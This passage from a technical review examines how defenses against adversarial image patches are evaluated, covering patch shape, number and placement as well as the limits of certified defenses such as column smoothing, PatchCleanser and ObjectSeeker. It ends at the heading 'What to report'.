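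The attacks differ in other ways too. Zheng and colleagues optimized the circular patch toward the label "person". That is an odd goal for a patch meant to hide people, and it may explain why the patch did little harm. "Cartoon" describes a patch's pattern more than its outline. The description of the test gives no patch areas, so the rectangle may have been larger than the other patches.

#### NAPGuard and the rectangle

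Zheng and colleagues conclude that NAPGuard does worse on irregular shapes than on squares and rectangles. They say this is because it marks patches with rectangular boxes and was trained only on rectangular patches. Their numbers don't fit this explanation. NAPGuard's AP50 was 26.3 points lower on the rectangle than on the square, although a rectangle is the kind of shape it should handle best. On the circle, the dog and the cartoon patch, it was only 1.2 to 4.5 points lower than on the square.

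Rectangular boxes are also less limiting than they seem. A box that fits tightly around a disc-shaped patch removes the whole patch, and the extra area it covers at the corners is only about 27% of the patch's area.

The average score of the other eight defenses is a rough measure of how hard each patch was. NAPGuard beat that average by 11.2 points on the square, 17.1 on the rectangle, 10.2 on the circle, 9.5 on the cartoon patch and 3.5 on the dog. The small lead on the dog may reflect a real weakness to irregular outlines, but a single patch from a single attack can't confirm that.

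Two other results suggest that AdvCloak's pattern did more damage than its shape. Segment and Complete did well against rectangles in Liu and colleagues' equal-area test, so its score of 4.17 against AdvCloak is probably not due to the rectangular shape. Zheng and colleagues also removed most of this weakness by retraining it on APDE, although the new training data contained none of AdvCloak's rectangles.

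A cleaner version of this test would use one attack method and one detector, optimize a patch for each equal-area mask, and include the undefended detector. Neither APDE nor the other recent work discussed here does this. Kumar and Agarwal's 2026 test of unseen patches uses only squares. In *Don't Lag, RAG*, Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues (2025) claim that their defense generalizes to diverse shapes. It compares parts of an image with a database of known patches, and then a vision-language model decides whether the image contains an attack. But the database includes square, round, triangular and realistic patches, so none of these types is new to the defense, and the paper doesn't report a separate score for each. A simple way to check the claim would be to remove every triangular patch from the database and then test on triangular patches.

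### One patch or several

Zheng and colleagues also tested one, two and three patches, using the T-SEA attack. The table gives the YOLOv3 detector's AP50 for people. The gain is the increase in AP50 over the undefended detector with the same number of patches.

| Defense | One patch | Two | Three | Gain with one | Gain with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.20 | 29.83 | 27.14 | – | – |
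| NutNet | 87.42 | 84.04 | 82.09 | 55.2 | 55.0 |
| NAPGuard | 87.37 | 85.23 | 83.10 | 55.2 | 56.0 |
| Ad-YOLO | 71.08 | 67.42 | 63.84 | 38.9 | 36.7 |
| Segment and Complete | 61.92 | 58.51 | 57.33 | 29.7 | 30.2 |

Comparing the defenses with an undefended detector changes Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that defenses generally become slightly less effective as the number of patches increases. From one patch to three, NutNet's AP50 fell by 5.3 points, but the undefended detector's fell by 5.1, so NutNet's contribution hardly changed. Among the nine defenses in the shape table, Ad-YOLO's gain over the undefended detector on YOLOv3 shrank the most, by 2.2 points. The shape table has no undefended row, so it doesn't allow the same comparison.

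Zheng and colleagues don't state whether they kept the total patch area constant. If every patch was full size, the attacker had three times the area but lowered the undefended detector's score by only five more points, perhaps because the first patch had already hidden most of the people it could. If they divided a fixed area among the patches, the extra five points are the effect of splitting it. The results don't show which is the case, and they don't apply to patches optimized against the defenses.

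#### Splitting a patch and adding patches

*SpaNN* kept the total patch area the same in its tests on object detectors with one and two patches. A single patch covered 20% of the object's box, while two patches covered 10% each and were placed on opposite sides of the box's center. The paper's defense, also called SpaNN, flags attacked images. It was trained only on images with single patches, so the two-patch attacks tested it on a number of patches it had not seen in training.

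Splitting the patch in two weakened the attack only slightly. The published percentages for INRIA are consistent with the single patch succeeding on 66 of 288 photographs and the pair on 61. Both patches in the pair were shrunken copies of one ready-made pattern, so two patches optimized together might have done better.

For classifiers, the researchers used one, two or four patches on ImageNet photographs. They started from a 32×32 patch and added mirrored regions, apparently of the same size, so the total area probably grew with the number of patches. The next table compares the two designs by each defense's accuracy, in percent, at telling attacked images from clean ones, counting only attacks that changed the model's output.

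| Defense | VOC, one patch | VOC, two half-area patches | ImageNet, one patch | ImageNet, two | ImageNet, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaNN | 86.13 | 91.15 | 96.66 | 96.64 | 97.33 |
| NAPGuard | 56.68 | 65.07 | 69.82 | 75.84 | 88.70 |
| Jedi | 65.15 | 62.26 | 89.07 | 82.98 | 80.01 |
| Themis | 80.45 | 83.52 | 97.66 | 63.90 | 57.79 |

Of the four defenses, Themis did best against one patch on ImageNet and worst against two. It covers one suspicious region at a time and raises an alarm if the model's output changes. When each of two patches can fool the model alone, covering one doesn't correct the output, so Themis raises no alarm. On VOC, Themis did slightly better against two patches than against one, possibly because each patch had half the area and was too weak to fool the model alone, though the ImageNet and VOC tests also used different models and attacks.

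NAPGuard did better with more patches in both designs, because it flags an image if it finds any patch and more patches give it more chances. Protecting the model is harder than flagging an image, since a find-and-erase defense that finds three of four patches may still leave a working attack.

A tester should run two series. The first divides a fixed total area into one, two and four patches, to show whether the defense depends on there being a single patch. The second adds more full-size patches, because a real attacker can put up another sticker. The report should give the total patch area and the model's score without the defense for every condition, so readers can tell the two series apart.

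The tester also needs a rule for how far apart to place the patches. A 35×35 square fits into a 224×224 image in 36,100 positions, giving about 650 million possible pairs, including overlapping ones. *DetectorGuard* used only 50 images and some of the possible locations in a similar evaluation because it required so much computation. The paper also notes that a detector's output for each object depends mostly on the pixels around it, so several patches do the most harm when they are close to the object and therefore to each other. Patches scattered across the whole image would be a weak test for a detector, even if there were many of them.

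## Choosing patch locations

Most tests try only one or a few of the 30,625 positions that a 50×50 square can take in a 224×224 image, so what the score means depends on how those positions are chosen.

### Four location rules

Let $s_i(\ell)$ equal 1 if the model gets image $i$ wrong with the patch at location $\ell$, and 0 if it gets the image right. With $N$ test images and a set $L$ of allowed locations, each rule estimates a different quantity:

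| Rule | Where the patch goes | What the error rate estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The same location $\ell_0$ in every image | The error at one point, $\frac1N\sum_i s_i(\ell_0)$ |
| Random | A new random location for each image | The average error, $\frac1N\sum_i \mathrm{mean}_{\ell\in L}\,s_i(\ell)$ |
| Searched | Wherever the attack's search leads | An approximate worst case, usually too low |
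| Exhaustive | Every location on a grid, keeping the worst for each image | The worst case on that grid, $\frac1N\sum_i \max_{\ell\in L}s_i(\ell)$ |

The measured error for the same model can vary widely with how the tester chooses patch locations. Suppose the patch causes an error at 10% of the allowed locations in every image. Testing one random location per image gives an error of about 10%. An exhaustive test, which counts an image as an error if the patch succeeds at any location, gives 100%. Using the same fixed location for every image could give anything from 0 to 100%.

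Papers also use "random" both for tests that average the results over random locations and for tests that try $n$ random locations on each image and keep the worst result. The second kind is a crude search for the worst case. If weak spots fill a fraction $p$ of the locations, it hits at least one with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. With 33 tries, that is 97% if weak spots fill 10% of the locations and 28% if they fill 1%. A report should therefore give the number of tries and say whether the score is their average or their worst result.

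A location can also be fixed relative to the object instead of the image. Liang and colleagues put every patch at the center of the person, so its position varied in the image but not on the body.

### Crossing training rules with attack rules

Rao and colleagues used fixed, random and searched locations both to train models and to attack them. Their 8×8 patch stayed off the central 10×10 pixels in every case, and their fixed location was three pixels from the top and left edges. The search changes the patch's content and location together:

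1. Start with random colors at a random allowed location.
2. Change each color value by a small step in the direction that increases the model's loss.
3. Try the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, and compute the loss at each new location.
4. Move it to the best of these if that increases the loss and keeps the patch off the center.
5. Repeat for 100 or 1,000 rounds, and keep the patch with the highest loss.

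A version that tries one random direction per round needs two passes through the network each round, compared with five for the full search.

Even the full search is far from exhaustive. Because the patch moves two pixels at a time, a run that starts in an even row and column stays in even rows and columns, so it can reach only 88 of the 336 allowed positions. The search also stops when no neighboring location is better, even if a much better one lies on the other side of the image. Repeating the search from many starting points, as Rao and colleagues did, reduces both problems.

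The table gives the robust error in percent for each combination of training and attack. Every attack made 33 attempts per image and kept the worst result.

| Patches in training | Signs, fixed | Signs, random | Signs, full search | CIFAR-10, fixed | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 95.4 | 98.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Random colors, random location | 6.7 | 69.2 | 79.9 | 94.5 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
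| Optimized, fixed location | 3.0 | 85.6 | 93.9 | 63.4 | 82.1 | 85.1 |
| Optimized, random location | 3.4 | 11.3 | 16.4 | 51.0 | 60.9 | 63.3 |
| Optimized, one-direction search | 3.1 | 7.6 | 10.4 | 40.4 | 54.2 | 62.8 |
| Optimized, full search | 3.3 | 7.4 | 10.6 | 27.9 | 39.6 | 45.1 |

On the traffic signs, the corner was a poor place to test defenses because the undefended model's error there was only 12.5%, which left little to improve. The four models trained on optimized patches had nearly equal errors in the corner, between 3.0% and 3.4%, but their errors at random locations ranged from 7.4% to 85.6%.

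Training on patches in the corner also prepared the model for other locations less well than training on unoptimized patches did. Under the random attack, the model trained on randomly colored squares all over the border had an error of 69.2%, 16 percentage points lower than the model trained on corner patches. Rao and colleagues suggest that a patch's location may affect robustness more than its content does.

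The full search added 8.3 points for the corner-trained model and 5.1 for the model trained at random locations, much less than the switch from fixed to random locations added. One likely reason is that the random attack already kept the worst of 33 locations. The search would probably have added far more over a random attack that tried only one location per image.

Searching for locations during training used more computation, which may be why it seems to produce the best CIFAR-10 model in the table. When Rao and colleagues trained at random locations but doubled the optimization steps from 25 to 50, the error under full search fell from 63.3% to 35.7%. That is lower than the 45.1% in the last row, which took up to 125 passes per training patch. On the traffic signs, the same change raised the error from 16.4% to 20.0%. A comparison of location rules for training therefore needs equal computation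 and preferably several training runs.

#### What the experiment left out

Rao and colleagues varied the patch size only against undefended models, and they never attacked their trained models with a patch in the center of the image. Their results therefore don't show whether a model trained on 8×8 squares near the border would resist a 10×10 square there, or an 8×8 square in the middle of a sign.

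Keeping patches off the center also limits where larger patches can go. An 8×8 square has 336 allowed positions, but an 11×11 square has only 84, all of them touching the edge. Rao and colleagues suggest that this restriction explains why the undefended traffic-sign model's error dropped slightly at 11×11. A tester who varies patch size under this rule should report how many positions each size has. Alternatively, the tester can allow the center and use a gray patch to measure how much of the error comes from hiding the object.

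### PatchMap: every second pixel

*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* tests every location on a grid instead of searching for one. Its dataset, PatchMap, uses ready-made textures from ImageNet-Patch with sides of 50, 25 and 10 pixels. The researchers moved each patch across the image in two-pixel steps, which gave a 112×112 grid of 12,544 locations. At each location, they recorded a ResNet-50 classifier's label and confidence. They counted an attack as successful if it changed a correct label to any other.

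For the 50×50 "plate" patch on ResNet-50, the success rate was 0.39 at random locations and 0.32 at preset offsets from the image center. It was 0.46 when the patch was placed to cover as much of the object as possible, using a segmentation network, which marks the pixels belonging to an object. With the worst location for each image, the rate was 0.84.

Guided placement therefore closed only 7 points of the 45-point gap between random locations and the worst case. The highest-impact locations were mostly on the object, but much of the object was not especially vulnerable. For a dog, the head mattered more than the rest of the body. A tester who simply puts the patch on the object will miss most of the failures that an exhaustive test finds.

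Guided placement also helps less than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports gains of 8 to 13 points over random or fixed placement. In the published table, the average gain across six models for the 50×50 plate patch is 5 points over random placement and 11 over preset locations.

The choice of location rule can even reverse the ranking of two patches. On ResNet-50, the plate patch beat the "guitar" patch at random locations, 0.39 to 0.32. At the worst location per image, the guitar patch won, 0.94 to 0.84. The plate patch works moderately well in many places, while the guitar patch works very well in fewer. PatchMap includes a measure that captures this difference:

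$$\mathrm{ASR}_q=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}\left(\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell\in L}s_i(\ell)>q\right)$$

$N$ is the number of images that the model classifies correctly without a patch, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition in parentheses holds and 0 otherwise. $\mathrm{ASR}_q$ is the share of these images on which the patch succeeds at more than a fraction $q$ of the locations. At $q=0$ it equals the worst-case success rate found by exhaustive search, and the area under its curve from 0 to 1 equals the average success rate over all locations, which is the expected result of random placement.

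#### How many maps there are

The preprint of *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* describes a sweep of ten patches at three sizes over 50,000 images, stored as 1.5 million maps. It also reports a total of about 1.1×10⁸ forward passes. At 12,544 locations per map, that is enough for fewer than 9,000 maps, or about 0.6% of the number described.

The journal version still contains the figure of 1.5 million, but its comparison table has a more plausible count of 2,000 images, two patches and three sizes. That makes 12,000 maps and 150.5 million placements. About 118 million of those placements lie completely inside the image, which is close to the lower total in the preprint. In the published reviews of *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, the researchers say they limited the first release to a small subset of patches to keep computation and storage manageable.

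The two patches are also not typical, because the researchers chose them for their high worst-case success in a pilot with 50 images. Their pilot results, 0.84 and 0.94, are identical to those in the table for the whole dataset. If that table reuses the pilot results, the 0.84 has a standard error of about 5 points, and the comparison with 0.39 may involve different images. Neither problem could account for a gap this large.

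#### Attack or occlusion

PatchMap doesn't separate the effect of the optimized pattern from the effect of covering part of the image, because it reports no results for a plain or random square on the same grid. The researchers even argued for guided placement because they expected a patch to do harm by hiding the pixels most important for recognition. The rise from 0.39 to 0.46 could come entirely from hiding more of the object.

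Taking the worst of 12,544 locations makes a control more important, because some images are so close to being misclassified that any small patch in the right place will cause an error. The 10×10 plate patch covers 0.2% of the image but succeeded in at least one location on 69% of images. Without a control, there is no way to tell how many of those images would also have been misclassified with a gray square instead.

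A tester can also place a gray square, which requires no optimization, at every location on the same grid and apply the conditional success rate of Liang and colleagues at each one. If the gray square changes an image's label at 400 locations, and the adversarial patch changes it at those 400 and 100 more, the pattern matters at the additional 100. The conditional worst-case rate is the share of images with at least one location where the adversarial patch changes the label and the gray square does not. The tester should report the gray square's worst-case rate beside it.

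### A detector study that found little effect

By contrast, Pavlitskaya, Polley and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection*, concluded that patch position had a minor effect. They attacked detectors that combine four successive frames from a car's camera, using a 71×71 universal patch that covered about 1% of the image. Average precision varied by only a few points across the 33 positions they tried.

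This result is compatible with PatchMap, because Pavlitskaya and colleagues averaged over images before comparing positions. With two images and two positions, for example, a patch might fool the detector on the first image only at the left position and on the second only at the right. Each position then has a 50% success rate, so position seems not to matter, but an attacker who can choose the position for each image always succeeds. PatchMap's worst-case rate allows a different position for each image.

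The detector was probably also too weak for position to make much difference. On the KITTI driving dataset, the patch lowered the undefended detector's average precision for cars from 74.82% to 13.62%, which leaves little room for a better position to do more damage. Rao and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 model left even less room, with an error of 99.9% when the patch was in the corner and 100% when it was at random locations. Location tends to matter more once a model has a defense. In Rao and colleagues' maps of attack locations, nearly every location could work against an undefended model, while patches had to reach particular spots to fool the adversarially trained ones. A tester therefore can't assume that location has the same effect on a defended model as on the undefended one.

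#### Moving a patch or optimizing a new one

It is unclear from the description of the 33-position test whether Pavlitskaya and colleagues optimized a new patch at each position, which can decide whether the attack succeeds. In *Suppress with a Patch*, a patch optimized at the center of the image had a 95% success rate against the detector YOLOv3 at exactly that position, but only about 18% after a shift of a single pixel. When the researchers placed the patch randomly during optimization, it tolerated movement better, with a success rate of 72% to 74% at varying positions. This was still more than 20 percentage points below the centered patch's best rate.

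This sensitivity is also a reason to check whether PatchMap's two-pixel steps are small enough. The researchers found no difference between one-pixel and two-pixel steps in a 50-image pilot, which they attribute to ResNet-50's first layer also moving in steps of two. The step size probably also mattered less because Pintor and colleagues optimized the ImageNet-Patch textures under random shifts. With a patch optimized at one exact position, or with another kind of network, a two-pixel grid could miss many locations where the attack works.

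The main location test should optimize a new patch at each location. Sliding one finished patch across the image may make a defense look effective everywhere except where that patch was optimized. A second test with one movable patch is worth adding because a printed sticker has to keep working as the camera moves.

### Where to put the test patches

Uniformly random sampling rarely picks some of the locations that matter most. A better test divides the image into regions, draws the same number of locations from each, and reports results for each region separately. The regions should also reflect where patches were placed during the defense's training. For instance, PBCAT trained mostly on squares near the center of the object's bounding box, so locations at the edge of the box or beside it are a harder test for that defense. If training covered every location, testing different locations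 can still find the worst case, but it doesn't test generalization to new locations.

#### On the object and beside it

For patches on the object, the tester can sample the patch's center from anywhere inside the object's bounding box and use a gray square to find locations where a patch would hide too much of the object. The image center needs its own test, even when the object is elsewhere. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) found that patches fooled ResNet classifiers most often near the center of the image, even in photographs selected to have the object in a corner. They suggest this happens because central pixels influence more of a ResNet's internal units.

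*DPatch* (2018) reports that random placement did not improve its attack on object detectors, and argues that location shouldn't matter because the detectors examine the whole image first. Later physical tests found that location did matter. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) described their patch as only somewhat location-invariant, and had to enlarge it when they placed it off to the side to hide distant objects. Schack and colleagues found that a patch stopped working when its edge was about 400 pixels from the object's box.

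That limit depends on the patch size, the resolution and the object, so 400 pixels is not a general standard. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors* (2018) divides the distance between patch and object by the object's longest side, which makes different images easier to compare. A tester could place patches touching the box, then at half that side's length away, and then at its full length away. As with very small patches, distances at which the undefended detector already resists the patch do not test the defense.

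#### At the border

A 50×50 square patch can occupy 30,625 positions in a 224×224 image, and only 696 of them (2.3%) touch the edge. Thirty random draws would include fewer than one of these on average, and ImageNet-Patch includes none, so a tester needs to draw border and corner positions separately.

These positions can matter a great deal. *TAPDreamer* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attacked robot-control models that predict how a scene will change as the robot acts. An optimized patch in the upper-left corner of one camera view cut the success rate of one model, FastWAM, from 97.65% to 0% over 40 tasks. A random patch of the same size in the same place left it at 81.45%.

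A sticker in a real scene can also extend beyond the frame. Cropping a patch changes its size and often its shape, so partly visible patches should be a separate condition from the border test.

#### On the token grid

Vision transformers cut the image into a grid of small squares called tokens, often 16×16 pixels each. A patch of that size can cover one token exactly or parts of up to four. Gu and colleagues found that such a patch fooled the transformer DeiT-small on 61.5% of images when it was aligned with a token and on 47.9% at random positions.

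A randomly placed patch almost never aligns with the token grid. A 16×16 square has 43,681 possible positions in a 224×224 image, and only 196 of them are aligned, so 100 random draws have a 36% chance of including an aligned one.

Alignment also affects how well a finished patch works after it is moved. On the smaller DeiT-tiny, a patch fooled the model on about 2% of images when moved by one pixel, but on about 29% when moved by a whole token (16 pixels). A test that moves a patch by only a few pixels could therefore make a transformer look much safer than one that moves it by 16.

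*On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (Croce and Hein, 2022) found that the advantage of aligning a patch with the tokens can disappear when the attacker picks the best position for each image. The paper tested all 196 aligned positions and 169 positions centered on the corners where four tokens meet. An adversarially trained DeiT-small had a robust accuracy of 24.7% against the best aligned patch per image, 22.5% against the best unaligned one, and 21.4% when the attacker could use either. An aligned patch may do better on average, but an attacker who can try many unaligned positions can find one that works just as well.

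Alignment matters for larger patches too. A 50×50 square completely covers nine tokens at some positions and only four at most others. The tester can sample some locations that start on a token boundary and others shifted by half a token in both directions. The tester should report the two results separately, because exact alignment is easy in a digital image but unrealistic for a printed sticker, as *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) points out.

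#### Searching on a limited budget

Random sampling takes a lot of compute when weak spots are rare. To have a 95% chance of hitting one, a tester must sample 29 locations per image if weak spots fill 10% of the area and 299 if they fill 1%, and run a new optimization at each.

Croce and Hein reduced the computation by optimizing the patch for 20 steps at each of the 365 positions, keeping the 20% with the highest loss in each group, and optimizing those for another 480 steps. This takes about 42,000 steps per image, compared with 182,500 for running all 500 steps at every position. It could miss a position where the attack progresses slowly at first, so a tester should check a few images with the full procedure.

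Other shortcuts choose candidate locations before optimizing the patch. *Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations* (2020) describes a fast search used by Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik. The search adds up the size of the gradient inside each possible location, keeps the top few and picks the one where the filled-in patch produces the highest loss. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) chooses locations with Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions behind a model's decision. On traffic signs, this placement beat random and central placement against vision transformers at two patch sizes.

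These shortcuts depend on what the network responds to before the attack, and a defense can change that. The tester should run them on the defended system and also test some random locations in every region. If random locations often give stronger attacks than the ones the search found, the search is too weak to estimate the worst case.

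## Testing certified defenses beyond their stated patch set

A location search can miss a location where a patch works. A certified defense avoids this problem because its proof covers every allowed location and every possible patch content. But its certified accuracy, however high, is no evidence about patches outside the stated set, against which the defense may still work or may fail completely.

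### Column smoothing and its vote count

The certificate in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) is simple enough to work out by hand. The classifier labels the image once for each position of a vertical band $b$ pixels wide, with everything outside the band blanked out, and the label with the most votes wins. A band that runs off one edge continues at the other, so an image 224 pixels wide gives 224 votes.

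A patch can change a vote only if it touches that band. If the patch is $m$ pixels wide and starts at column $i$, it touches the bands that start anywhere from column $i-b+1$ to column $i+m-1$. That makes $m+b-1$ bands. In each of them, the attacker can at worst take a vote from the winning label and give it to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. The label is safe if

$$n_1-n_2>2(m+b-1)$$

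where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up.

Suppose $b=25$ and the vote is 182 to 42. A patch 45 pixels wide touches 69 bands, so the worst possible result is 113 to 111 and the label doesn't change. At 46 pixels the worst case is a tie, and the outcome depends on the tie-breaking rule. A patch 50 pixels wide touches 74 bands and could turn the vote into 108 to 116, so there is no certificate. An attack may still not exist at that width, because the attacker would have to flip nearly all 74 votes.

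The formula doesn't depend on the patch's height, so the example image is also safe from an upright strip 45 pixels wide and 224 high, which covers 20% of the image. A strip 10 pixels high across the whole width covers only 4.5% of the image but touches every band, while the same strip turned upright touches 34 bands. The table gives the formula's results for both strips and for the equal-area masks from the shape test, with $b=25$ and the worst placement of each mask.

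| Mask | Bands touched | Lead must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10-pixel strip, upright | 34 | 68 |
| 25×100 rectangle, upright | 49 | 98 |
| 50×50 square | 74 | 148 |
| Disc, radius 28.2 | 81 | 162 |
| Two 35×35 squares | 118 | 236 |
| 25×100 rectangle, sideways | 124 | 248 |
| Eyeglass-like frame, sideways | 124 | 248 |
| Four 25×25 squares | 196 | 392 |
| 10-pixel strip, sideways | 224 | 448 |

The lead can never exceed 224, so this method can't certify any image against the last five masks. These masks cover about the same area as the square, so it would be false to describe the defense as "certified against patches of up to 5% of the image". An accurate description for the example image would be "certified against one patch up to 45 pixels wide".

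*Filtered-ViT* (2025), which proposes a defense against multiple patches, raises a similar objection to smoothing certificates. It notes that artifacts in medical images may be irregular or spread over several regions.

Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 images against 5×5 patches and 13.9% of ImageNet images against 42×42 patches. They also attacked their smoothed CIFAR-10 model with faint noise over the whole image, which can affect all of the model's votes at once. It did somewhat worse than an undefended model, so a certified defense can be a slight disadvantage against attacks outside its stated set.

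### PatchCleanser when the patch is one pixel too large

PatchCleanser masks the image in up to two rounds. In the first, it classifies the image once under each mask and returns the label if all the predictions agree. Otherwise, it takes each masked image that gave a minority prediction, adds every second mask in turn, and returns that prediction if it never changes. If every minority prediction changes, it returns the majority label. Xiang and colleagues prove that this procedure always gives the correct label if the classifier is right under every pair of masks on the clean image and at least one mask covers the patch completely.

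The assumed patch size determines the masks. For an image of side $n$, an assumed patch side $p$ and $k$ mask positions along each axis, the step between masks and the mask's side are

$$s=\left\lceil\frac{n-p+1}{k}\right\rceil,\qquad M=p+s-1$$

With $n=224$, $p=32$ and $k=6$, the step is 33 pixels and each mask is 64 pixels wide. The first mask covers pixels 0 to 63 and the next covers 33 to 96. A 33-pixel patch that covers pixels 32 to 64 extends one pixel beyond each mask, even though each mask is almost twice as wide as the patch.

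If every masked copy still contains part of the patch, an attacker could in principle make all the first-round predictions agree on a wrong label. PatchCleanser would then return that label without starting the second round. Certified accuracy for this set of masks therefore drops to zero at 33 pixels.

The actual protection probably declines more slowly. A 33×33 square escapes full coverage at 4% of all positions, a 40×40 square at 34% and a 48×48 square at 67%. For the 33×33 square, the best mask in those cases leaves only a one-pixel-wide line exposed, which may be too little to fool the classifier. A tester should calculate the uncovered positions and attack there, because a random 33×33 placement would hit one only about once in 24 tries.

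Xiang and colleagues warn that underestimating the patch's size or shape undermines robustness, but their size experiments test only correct estimates and overestimates. When they kept the patch at 32×32 and increased the assumed area to as much as four times the actual area, clean accuracy barely changed and certified accuracy gradually fell.

They also report certified accuracy on ImageNet for a range of patch sizes: 62.1% at 32×32, 46.1% at 64×64 and 20.5% at 112×112. Each result uses a different set of masks matched to that patch size, so the results don't test generalization to larger patches. They do show that a defender who assumes a patch 64 pixels wide instead of 32 loses 16 points of certified accuracy, but gets a guarantee that covers patches up to twice as wide.

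#### Adding shapes and a second patch

A defender can enlarge the stated patch set by adding masks. Xiang and colleagues covered every upright rectangle of up to 1% of the image by using masks for six rectangles, from 5×224 to 224×5, chosen so that any such patch fits inside at least one. To cover two patches, they used every pair of masks, so the proof requires correct predictions under four masks at once. The table gives certified accuracy in percent on 500 images from each dataset. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

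| Stated set | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1% square | 68.2 | 96.6 | 92.6 |
| Any one rectangle up to 1% | 49.8 | 91.8 | 82.6 |
| One 2% square | 63.2 | 95.6 | 91.2 |
| Two 1% squares | 45.8 | 89.2 | 76.6 |

On ImageNet, allowing any rectangle caused an 18-point drop, and splitting a 2% square into two caused a 17-point drop. Doubling the area of a single square caused a drop of only 5 points, so a report that varies only the size of one square would miss the larger drops.

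### ObjectSeeker needs no patch size, but it does need a number

ObjectSeeker protects object detectors from hiding attacks. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image, hides everything on one side of each line in turn, runs the detector on what remains, and merges the detections. Unless a single patch is very large, it lies entirely on one side of some line, whatever its shape, so the masks don't depend on an assumed patch size.

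The proof depends on a stated patch size and shape. For every allowed location, it checks that some mask removes the patch while the detector still finds the object. Xiang and colleagues report certified recall, the share of objects that no patch in the stated set can hide. The table gives certified recall in percent for the VOC photographs, at a setting where the detector finds 80% of objects in clean images. Patches in the "far" column are more than 10% of the image's height and width away from the object.

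| Patches | Far | Close | On the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1% square | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| One 1% rectangle, from 16:1 to 1:16 | 58.8–58.9 | 46.6–46.7 | 16.8–21.3 |
| Two 0.5% squares (200 images) | 51.7 | 24.6 | 5.1 |

Patch shape made little difference to ObjectSeeker's results. In a separate test, enlarging the patch from 1% to 10% of the image hardly changed the results for far and close patches, but certified recall fell for patches on the object. ObjectSeeker kept the same settings throughout, so these results, unlike PatchCleanser's size results, show how one fixed defense performs across sizes and shapes.

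The number of patches matters much more. With one patch in the top left corner and another in the bottom right, every half of the image contains a patch, so the ordinary masks never give the detector a clean view. For the last row, Xiang and colleagues had to build new masks from all pairs of the old ones. (Zheng and colleagues' APDE benchmark also runs ObjectSeeker against one and two patches, but gives no result for three.)

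These certificates also use a weaker criterion than normal detection scores. An object counts as safe if the detector still reports a correctly labeled box that overlaps it at all, so certified recall can't be compared with AP50.

### Certifying shapes the model never trained on

A tester can use a certificate to measure generalization by computing it for patches not used in training. Chiang and colleagues did this in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, using intervals instead of masks or votes. For a given patch location, every pixel under the patch may take any value from 0 to 1, and every other pixel keeps its exact value. The method calculates the range of possible values in each layer of the network. If a linear layer has weights $W$ and bias $v$, and its inputs have midpoints $c$ and half-widths $r$, its outputs have midpoints $Wc+v$ and half-widths $|W|r$.

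The image is certified at that location if the correct label beats every other label throughout the final range. The method repeats this for every location, or 784 times for a 5×5 patch on a 32×32 image. A certificate for a square also covers any shape that fits inside that square.

Lines and long rectangles don't fit inside the square, so Chiang and colleagues needed new certificates to test these shapes. The table gives certified accuracy in percent against patches of about 25 pixels for models trained on squares. MNIST is a set of small images of handwritten digits.

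| Dataset | Square | Parallelogram | Diamond | Rectangle | Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 59.7 | 55.2 | 53.6 | 50.9 | 32.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30.3 | 30.7 | 30.1 | 25.1 | 29.0 |

They describe the generalization as surprisingly good, with losses of at most 5 points in most MNIST cases. Losses are that small in six of the eleven cases they tested, but most of those six involve very small patches. At 25 pixels, only the parallelogram stays within 5 points, and the line loses 27.

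With this design, the gap can't be missed because an attack was too weak. But interval bounds are loose, so a low score for lines could come partly from the proof rather than the model. The looseness was small for 5×5 squares on MNIST, where certified accuracy was 62.0% and accuracy under actual attack was 66.1%. Chiang and colleagues give no matching attack result for lines.

### Certified methods from 2025 and 2026

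The newest methods extend what can be certified, but most still assume a single square patch. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) applies PatchCleanser to classifiers that give an image several labels. As the assumed patch grew to 32% of the image, average precision on clean images fell from 85.7% to 70.0%, while certified average precision fell almost to zero, so good clean performance is weak evidence that a guarantee still holds.

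*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* certifies a weaker property, that the defense will raise a warning if a patch changes the label. It tests a wide range of patch sizes, as well as different patch arrangements with a total area of 1%. The arrangement test is closer to the separate test of patch number that this report recommends.

In November 2026, *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* described a classifier trained on images covered by pairs of PatchCleanser's masks, so the assumed patch size affects the training as well as the proof. Testers who rebuild the masks for a larger patch should say whether they also retrained the classifier. Without retraining, the new certified accuracy is a fair test of how well the training carries over to another patch size.

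PatchCleanser's certificate applies to clean, labeled test images. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of check can't certify an image once a patch has changed the classifier's answer, because the mask that removes the patch changes the answer back and breaks the agreement the check requires. A certificate for such an image has to account for both the existing patch and a second one, which MRCert does with up to four masks.

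MRCert correctly labeled and certified 35.1% of successfully attacked ImageNet photographs with 16×16 patches and 24.8% with 32×32 patches. PatchCURE, an earlier masking defense, certified none. On clean images, MRCert's certified accuracy for 32×32 patches was 39.5%, lower than PatchCURE's 53.4%. Zhou and colleagues also found that PatchCURE and a recent smoothing defense could not certify any image against two 48×48-pixel patches, which together cover 9% of the image.

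### What to report

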